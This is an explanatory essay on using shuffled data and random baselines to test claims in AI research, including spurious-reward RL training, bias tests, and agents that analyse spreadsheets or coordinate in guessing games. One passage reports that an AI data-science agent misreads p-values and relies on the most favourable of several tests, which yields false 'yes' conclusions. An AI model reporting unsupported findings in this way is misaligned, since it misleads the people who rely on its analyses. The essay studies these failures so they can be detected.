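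Researchers now scramble feedback in prompts as well. In *TR-ICRL* (2026), a model answers a question, reads a message rewarding or criticising its answer, and tries again. Qwen2.5-7B generally did worse with spurious messages than with real ones, but better than the plain baseline. The gap between real and spurious messages is the part of the gain that depends on their content. The rest could come from having another try. Random feedback can also be accurate by chance, as when a message says "incorrect" about a question the model always gets wrong.

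### Random rewards

Random rewards caused a bigger surprise. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each training question, and a program gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. A popular algorithm, GRPO, then turns each reward r into an "advantage":

A = (r − average r in the group) / (standard deviation of r in the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

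In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correctness check with less and less informative rewards, including a coin flip. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which scored 49.4 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark before this training. The table shows its gains in percentage points on MATH-500 and on the 2024 AIME, a competition for school students.

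| What earned a reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

A researcher who had tested only the correct rewards might have credited them with the full 29.1-point gain. Subtracting the gain from coin-flip rewards, which serve as the null model, leaves 7.7 points.

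Random rewards also produced large gains when the probability of rewarding an answer was 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, so the result wasn't one lucky run. But they generally left models from other families, Llama and OLMo, no better or made them worse. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than the models' training data, the uninformative rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The exam has 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

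### Where do the gains come from?

A coin flip favours no answer on average. Even if most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalised ones. The noise can be put into a formula, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, use to describe faulty rewards:

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers rewarded) − (share of right answers rejected)

The useful signal in a reward is proportional to J. When Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, J was 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 75.9 per cent with clean rewards. When they reversed half, J was zero and the model learned nothing. Coin-flip rewards also have a J of zero, so any gain from training on them must come from something other than the reward signal.

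Shao and colleagues point to the optimiser, GRPO, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's old probability. If it is 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.80 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06. This "clipping" may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its answers, although it can't run the code. After training on random rewards, it did so in up to 95.6 per cent. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for answers without it.

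If those two accuracies stayed the same, the extra code would raise the score by about 10 points, roughly half the gain. Direct evidence that code helps comes from making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score to 64.4 per cent without any training. The same opening cut Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent.

The evidence that clipping explains the gains is weaker. Without clipping, random rewards didn't reproduce the steady improvement, but those runs varied greatly with the random seed, and some still improved. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on the effect of clipping and concludes that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. The paper also reports gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. It argues that random rewards harm strong models less because they write fewer wrong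 answers that could be rewarded. That seems to explain small losses in strong models better than it explains a 21-point gain.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. They then generated new arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave steady improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that training with spurious rewards makes Qwen2.5 retrieve stored answers.

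This is strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500, and good evidence that random rewards don't improve its mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence that memory caused the gains, because being new is not the only way long sums differ from MATH-500 problems.

Some of the gain also reflects a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template, the standard text wrapped around a question, made the untrained model perform much worse, so part of the apparent gain in reasoning was adaptation to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 per cent over the default prompt. If that means percentage points from the same starting score, random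 rewards beat the irrelevant prompt by only 2 points and correct rewards by about 10.

### The same rewards, different models

Contamination can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that training OLMo-2 with random rewards could improve its performance on newly generated arithmetic problems. OLMo-2's developers release versions from throughout its training, and the study used two of them: one from the end of general pre-training and one from slightly later, after a small amount of more specialised text. The researchers then trained both on exactly the same written answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination.

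| Who wrote the answers | Who trained on them | Starting score | Average gain (points) | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | Later version | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | Earlier version | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | Later version | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The answers and rewards were identical, so answer quality can't explain why the later version gained more. Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can reveal "reachability", which is how far a model could get with further training from its current state.

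The run that reached 80 per cent gained 66.5 points, and all 16 runs together gained about 72, so the other 15 gained less than half a point each on average. Training on random rewards seems to act as a random walk that occasionally leads to a large improvement. The rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, but choosing the best run by its accuracy does use that information. Still, choosing the best of 16 runs couldn't produce an 80 per cent score unless the model was already close to being able to do the task. The last row is better evidence of a general effect, because its average gain doesn't depend on a single run.

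Mao and colleagues also replaced the training questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem remained, the best of 32 runs raised the model's score on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, scores never rose above 23 per cent. In the successful runs, the model improved without real questions or real rewards, which suggests that it was learning to use an ability it already had.

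Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of these gains an open question. They found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and they recommend testing several model families and reporting random-reward and format-reward baselines. In the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues write that the gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements", and the later version of the paper also recommends such baselines as controls. If a new training signal doesn't beat random rewards on the same model, its gains aren't evidence that the model learned anything from it.

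### Reasoning from the wrong problem

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. In 2025, Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested whether models learn from the content of these steps. They trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a record of a search algorithm solving it, and the correct path. In one version of the training data, they paired each maze with the record from a different maze.

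Swapping the records keeps their format and vocabulary and breaks only their link to the problem. Models trained on swapped records found correct paths about as often as models trained on the original records, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

This shows that intermediate steps can help a model without being a valid argument for its answer. They may help by giving it more computation before it answers. A small model trained only on mazes gets a correct path in every example, so it can learn the task from the paths without relying on the content of the steps. Large language models learn from varied human text and may well use what they write, so the result doesn't show that the steps are irrelevant in those models.

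### Languages that no one could speak

The linguist Noam Chomsky and others have argued that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and so can't tell us much about how people learn. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 models on English and on scrambled versions of it. The models learned real English more easily, which suggested that they share some human learning biases.

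Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment with nine languages and reached the opposite conclusion. They used six kinds of scrambling, all with fixed rules. One swapped neighbouring words, another reversed the whole sentence, and another put words in an order that depended only on sentence length.

Anyone who knows a fixed scrambling rule can undo it, so each original sentence corresponds to exactly one scrambled sentence with the same probability. A perfect learner would therefore learn to predict both languages equally well. If a real model predicts one less well, the difference comes from the model's biases or limited training, not from lost information. Shuffling every sentence at random would remove information, so any learner would do worse.

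The measure was perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words.

Some scrambling rules also add a marker to the sentence, so the ordinary text used as a baseline must include the same marker. Suppose a ten-word sentence has a perplexity of 50 and the added marker has a perplexity of 10. The average over the 11 items falls to about 43, although the words themselves are no easier to predict. Comparing the scrambled language with ordinary text that lacks the marker would make the scrambled language look easier to learn than it is.

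Ziv and colleagues therefore put the same marker into the unscrambled text. For the reversed languages, the baseline has the marker in the same place but keeps the original word order. For a rule that puts a marker three words after each verb, the baseline puts it immediately after the verb. Each language and its baseline then differ in the rule but not in the amount of text.

Real languages were easier in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about half (p = 0.892). Differences between languages were much larger than those between a language and its scrambled versions. For example, every version of Russian, real or scrambled, was harder than any version of most other languages.

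The overall split was even, but results varied by rule. Real languages were easier in eight of nine comparisons with swapped neighbours, but in only two of nine with full reversal, so a model could have a human-like preference for some rules and not for others. The test treats the 54 comparisons as independent, although several share a baseline, and it counts only which language was easier, not by how much.

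The study also doesn't settle why its result differs from Kallini's. Ziv and colleagues split text into words differently and used other training settings, but they argue that a theory about human language shouldn't depend on such details. That is a fair objection to using learning curves as evidence that models share a human bias, but it applies equally to using them as evidence that models don't.

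### How many answers change anyway?

Sometimes a model should do just as well on the scrambled version, and a difference suggests a problem. For example, if changing a patient's gender changes a model's diagnosis, that may be a sign of bias. Models also change their answers after harmless rewording, so a test for bias should compare how often the diagnosis changes in each case.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested this on 919 medical exam questions for which gender shouldn't matter. They made one version of each question by swapping words such as "he" and "she", and another by paraphrasing one sentence. Both edits changed about the same share of the text.

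| Answers that changed | After gender swap | After paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
| 70-billion-parameter model | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |

For the smaller model, the difference is about seven questions. Without the paraphrases, someone could have attributed all 137 changed answers to gender. The larger model may have a small real sensitivity to gender, which the paper's abstract does not mention. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model gave each answer, supports this (p = 0.016).

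The size of a paraphrase affects how many answers change. On one question about a set of 100 medical cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 6 to 14 per cent as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5 to 60 per cent. A one-word gender swap would therefore look harmless if compared with a long paraphrase, and a heavy change of style would look dangerous if compared with a tiny one.

Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to re-examine an earlier study of those 100 cases, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after correction. All five involved exaggerated, colourful language and the smaller of two Llama models, and none involved gender. Rerunning the model on an unchanged prompt was too weak a baseline. In 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit's effect exceeded the random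 variation between reruns, but in 12 of those 14 it didn't exceed the effect of paraphrasing.

The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 per cent of the smaller model's answers. But it could easily miss a weak effect with only 100 cases. A paraphrase may also alter the meaning slightly, which raises the baseline and makes real effects harder to find.

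A more basic limitation of counting changed answers is that it ignores direction. Suppose a paraphrase changes 15 of 100 treatment decisions, eight towards more treatment and seven towards less. A gender swap also changes 15, but all towards less. The counts are the same, even though only the gender swap shows a bias towards less treatment.

Yang and colleagues therefore also measured the direction of the effect, using short biographies of professors and nurses. Making the person female lowered the odds that Qwen3-32B would choose "professor" by about 40 per cent. The model was usually so confident that this rarely changed its answer, and gender swaps did so only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases. The bias was consistent across thousands of biographies, but a count of changed answers would have made it look negligible.

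## Do findings by and about AI agents survive shuffled data?

AI agents can now take a spreadsheet and a question, choose and run statistical tests, and write up a conclusion. Shuffling the spreadsheet first is a way to check such an agent, because it removes the relationship in question and the right answer becomes "no".

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI agent, on 11 published data sets. Each came with a yes/no question, such as whether referees give more red cards to footballers with darker skin. To create null data, the researchers shuffled every column independently. The agent analysed each data set 100 times shuffled and 100 times unshuffled, and scored its answer each time from 0 (a strong "no") to 100 (a strong "yes"). Between runs, the researchers also varied details that shouldn't matter, such as the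 column names or a hint about the expected answer.

The average score on shuffled data was between 7 and 32, so the agent usually gave the correct answer, "no". In five data sets, the mean and standard deviation were low enough that at most three of the 100 shuffled runs can have scored above 50. In two others, the standard deviation was almost 20, so there could have been many more false "yes" answers.

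Two mistakes explain most of them. The first was misreading p-values. When asked whether having children makes extramarital affairs less likely, the agent found p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, which are no evidence of an effect, yet scored its answer 80. The second was running several tests and relying on the most favourable. When asked whether children's tendency to copy others varies with age and culture, the agent found nothing for age, but several of the eight sites stood out (the lowest p-value was about 0.006), and it answered 70. By then it had estimated about 16 effects, and the smallest of 16 independent p-values would be 0.006 or lower by chance about 9 per cent of the time.

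An agent that always said "no" would do perfectly on shuffled data, much as do-nothing agents pass impossible tasks, so agents must also be tested on the real data. Rewolinski and colleagues trust a "yes" only if the average score on the real data is significantly above 50 and the real and shuffled scores hardly overlap. A single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 data sets, but only five passed both checks.

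The other six weren't all errors, since in five the agent's average answer on the real data was already "no". Only one, on whether schools with fewer students per teacher get better results, averaged a "yes" (56) and failed the overlap check. According to the paper, this outcome means the conclusion may not be grounded in the data. But the agent averaged 17 on the shuffled version, so it clearly responded to the data. The overlap seems to come from the agent's inconsistency on the real data, where its answers had a standard deviation of 20.

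Shuffling every column is also a weak null. If richer districts have both more teachers and better results, an agent that ignored income could pass both checks. The researchers also tried a stricter null, in which a real relationship explained only 1 per cent of the variation. The football and mortgage data sets no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer "yes" there too.

Asking an agent how stable a conclusion is doesn't replace rerunning the analysis. A second agent estimated how many of 100 reruns would give a higher score, and its estimates correlated with the true share at only 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

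### Agents that choose among tests

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents given opposing prior beliefs often drew opposing conclusions from the same data. Each shuffle therefore has to repeat the agent's choices about how to analyse the data, just as it has to repeat the selection when someone picks the best of several prompts. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) recommends running shuffled labels through the whole analysis.

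*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses shuffled data to test a method that searches for the kinds of question a language model gets wrong. The paper shuffled the errors among the questions 50,000 times, separately in the set used to find patterns and the set used to confirm them. On one benchmark, with 100 random "decoy" patterns for comparison, the method found at least one false pattern in 22.6 per cent of shuffles and confirmed a false pattern in 8.4 per cent. With 1,000 decoys, the rates fell to 9.8 and 3.7 per cent.

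Another remedy is to count every test the agent runs. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, let an agent design one test after another and convert each p-value into an "e-value":

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

If the null hypothesis is true, each e-value averages at most 1, and the probability that their product reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, no matter when the agent stops. In one example, p-values of 1, 0.0088 and 0.00047 gave e-values of 0.5, 5.3 and 23, which fits κ = 0.5. A test that failed to run seems to have counted as another 0.5, so the product was about 31, enough to reject the null hypothesis. The guarantee holds only if each p-value is valid. An agent that tried five versions of a test and reported only the best would still get too many false positives.

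### Do groups of agents coordinate?

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studied agents as subjects. Ten copies of GPT-4.1 each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see each other's guesses or know how many players there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth, so a group does better if its members take different roles.

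Riedl looked for synergy, which is information about two agents' next guesses that their current guesses give only in combination. Two shuffles serve as null models. The first randomly reassigns each round's guesses among the agents, which keeps each round's total but removes any lasting roles. The second cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges the blocks. The paper describes this second shuffle as breaking the alignment between agents, but according to its appendix all the agents' guesses move together, so it mainly breaks the order of the rounds.

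Agents that ignore each other could beat both nulls, because it matters who made which guess and in what order even if each agent only adjusts its own last guess after every report. Riedl therefore also subtracted either a steady trend or the behaviour of simulated agents that each do a binary search, always guessing the middle of the remaining range. The table gives p-values for synergy from a version of the analysis that sorts guesses into three levels.

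| Instructions to the agents | Steady trend removed | Binary search removed |
|---|---|---|
| The rules only | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| A persona for each agent | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| A persona, plus advice to think about the others | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two corrections lead to opposite conclusions. Riedl considers the binary-search null stricter and attributes the 0.991 to low power. That may be right, but it leaves a single p-value of 0.025 among three, which wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The simulated agents are also deterministic, unlike the real ones, so the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to coordination.

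Another measure compares how well the whole group and its separate members predict what happens next:

S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(X₁₀ now; V next)]

Here, I is mutual information, V is the group's error and X₁ to X₁₀ are the agents' guesses. Only about 3.5 per cent of the 600 groups had a significantly high S, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance. Yet combining all 600 p-values gave an overall p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen if most of the p-values are slightly low without being significant, so a small flaw in the null model, repeated in every group, would also look like overwhelming evidence.

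There is better evidence that the advice to think about others changes how groups behave. Riedl assigned the instructions at random, and the guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error better than in the rearranged data only in groups given this advice (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴). But the guesses of three agents predicted it no better than those of the best two, and groups given the advice weren't significantly more successful. Because the agents interact only through the shared feedback, coordination is hard to distinguish from ten similar reactions to the same message. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) presents the study as a test of whether emergence is genuine and repeats the study's description of the advice as a "control parameter" that leads groups out of chaos. I think the results support the more modest claim that the advice makes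 groups more predictable.

### Simulated customers

Some companies test messages on customer personas played by a language model. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) asked such personas whether they would buy a product that another customer had described. They used several wordings of each message because models are sensitive to phrasing.

To measure false positives, researchers split 50 wordings of a message about sneakers into two halves and tested whether the personas preferred one half. With 50 personas, the sign test, which counts how many personas lean each way, found a "significant" preference in 31 to 72 per cent of samples, excluding one model that always said "yes". The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the strength of each preference, failed in the same way.

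Both tests assume that the personas are independent, but they are one model reading the same sentences. If one half happens to contain more inviting wordings, most personas will lean towards it. Suppose 35 of 50 do. The sign test gives p = 0.007, although a single inviting sentence may be the cause. If the preferences of any two personas have a correlation of r, then n personas give as precise an average as

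n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.2, 50 personas are worth 4.6 and a million are worth 5.

The valid test shuffles wordings. It pairs each wording of message A with one of message B and averages the difference over all the personas. Each shuffle then swaps the A and B labels within randomly chosen pairs, as in Darwin's experiment with maize, and every persona's answers move together. With 50 personas, this gave false positives 2 to 8 per cent of the time. (The paper's mathematical model gives both messages the same wording effects, which would cancel out and leave the sign test with nothing to go wrong. In the experiment the two halves had different wordings, so the effects didn't cancel.)

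Asking a question in more wordings also improves detection more than repeating it. For one Mistral model, asking 50 personas each question 20 times instead of five left the detection rate for a preference between sneakers and boots at 16 per cent, while using 20 wordings instead of five raised it to 67 per cent.

Five wordings are too few for this test. They allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of swaps, so the lowest exact two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. With six wordings, the minimum is 0.031. Helm and Priebe nevertheless report significant results with five. Their p-value comes from random swaps and leaves out the 1 that the usual formula adds, so it can fall below 0.05 by chance.

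### What do models prefer?

Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had models choose between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities. Five models chose the larger number 70 to 79 per cent of the time and tended to choose names that start with a vowel.

Each model gave 20,000 answers per category, but these covered only 200 pairs, each in two orders and with 50 phrasings of the question. A model that favours "Olivia" will choose it repeatedly, which is weak evidence that vowels affect its choices. The researchers therefore shuffled the items 25,000 times, treated each random order as the model's hypothetical true ranking, and used it to decide the same 200 pairs. In three such rankings, features of names and numbers "won" between 32 and 61 per cent of the time by chance.

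Blumer and colleagues describe this as a test of whether a hidden factor could explain the preferences, but it excludes only hidden factors unrelated to the feature. Shuffling the ranking breaks its link with every property of an item at once. If models rank names higher when they are popular with today's parents, and many of those names start with a vowel, the effect of starting with a vowel will also exceed the null.

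The researchers address this with a regression and with pairs of items that differ in one feature and match as closely as possible on the others. In the original pairs, multiples of ten won 37 to 52 per cent of the time, so models seemed indifferent or averse to them. In the matched pairs, however, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 percentage points.

Matching controls only for features on the researchers' list, which doesn't include how often an item occurs in ordinary text. Round numbers are common in text, so familiarity could explain that result. It could also explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured cities from ancient history and mythology, such as Rome and Atlantis, over names based on medieval trades, such as Cooper's Barrel. A better null for this question would shuffle the ranking only among items that are about equally common in text.

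### Which unit should the shuffle move?

A shuffle has to move whatever varies independently, and that depends on the claim. The same survey can support three claims of increasing scope.

| Claim | What must vary independently |
|---|---|
| This model's personas prefer these particular sentences | Personas |
| They prefer sneakers to boots, however the message is worded | Wordings |
| Language models in general prefer sneakers | Models |

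The sign test is suitable for the first claim and is a mistake only when used for the second. The third claim needs evidence from many models, because models can differ. Helm and Priebe found that two models of the same size, one from Mistral and one from Qwen, preferred different shoes.

The ten agents in a guessing-game group share feedback, so they don't behave independently. A permutation test of the advice to think about others would therefore shuffle the instructions among whole groups.

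Repeated runs of an AI analyst on the same data are independent evidence about the analyst, but not about the world. On the mortgage data, the agent's average score of 53.5 was significantly above 50 (p = 0.023). Another thousand runs could make that p-value tiny, but they would add no mortgage applications to the data.

An agent in Huang and colleagues' system tested whether the DNA around one gene contains unusually many variants linked to immune traits by comparing that region with 500 random regions of the same length. Comparing whole regions keeps neighbouring variants together, as block shuffles do for drifting brain recordings. But a random region may contain few genes or none, so the result could still reflect how many genes are nearby.
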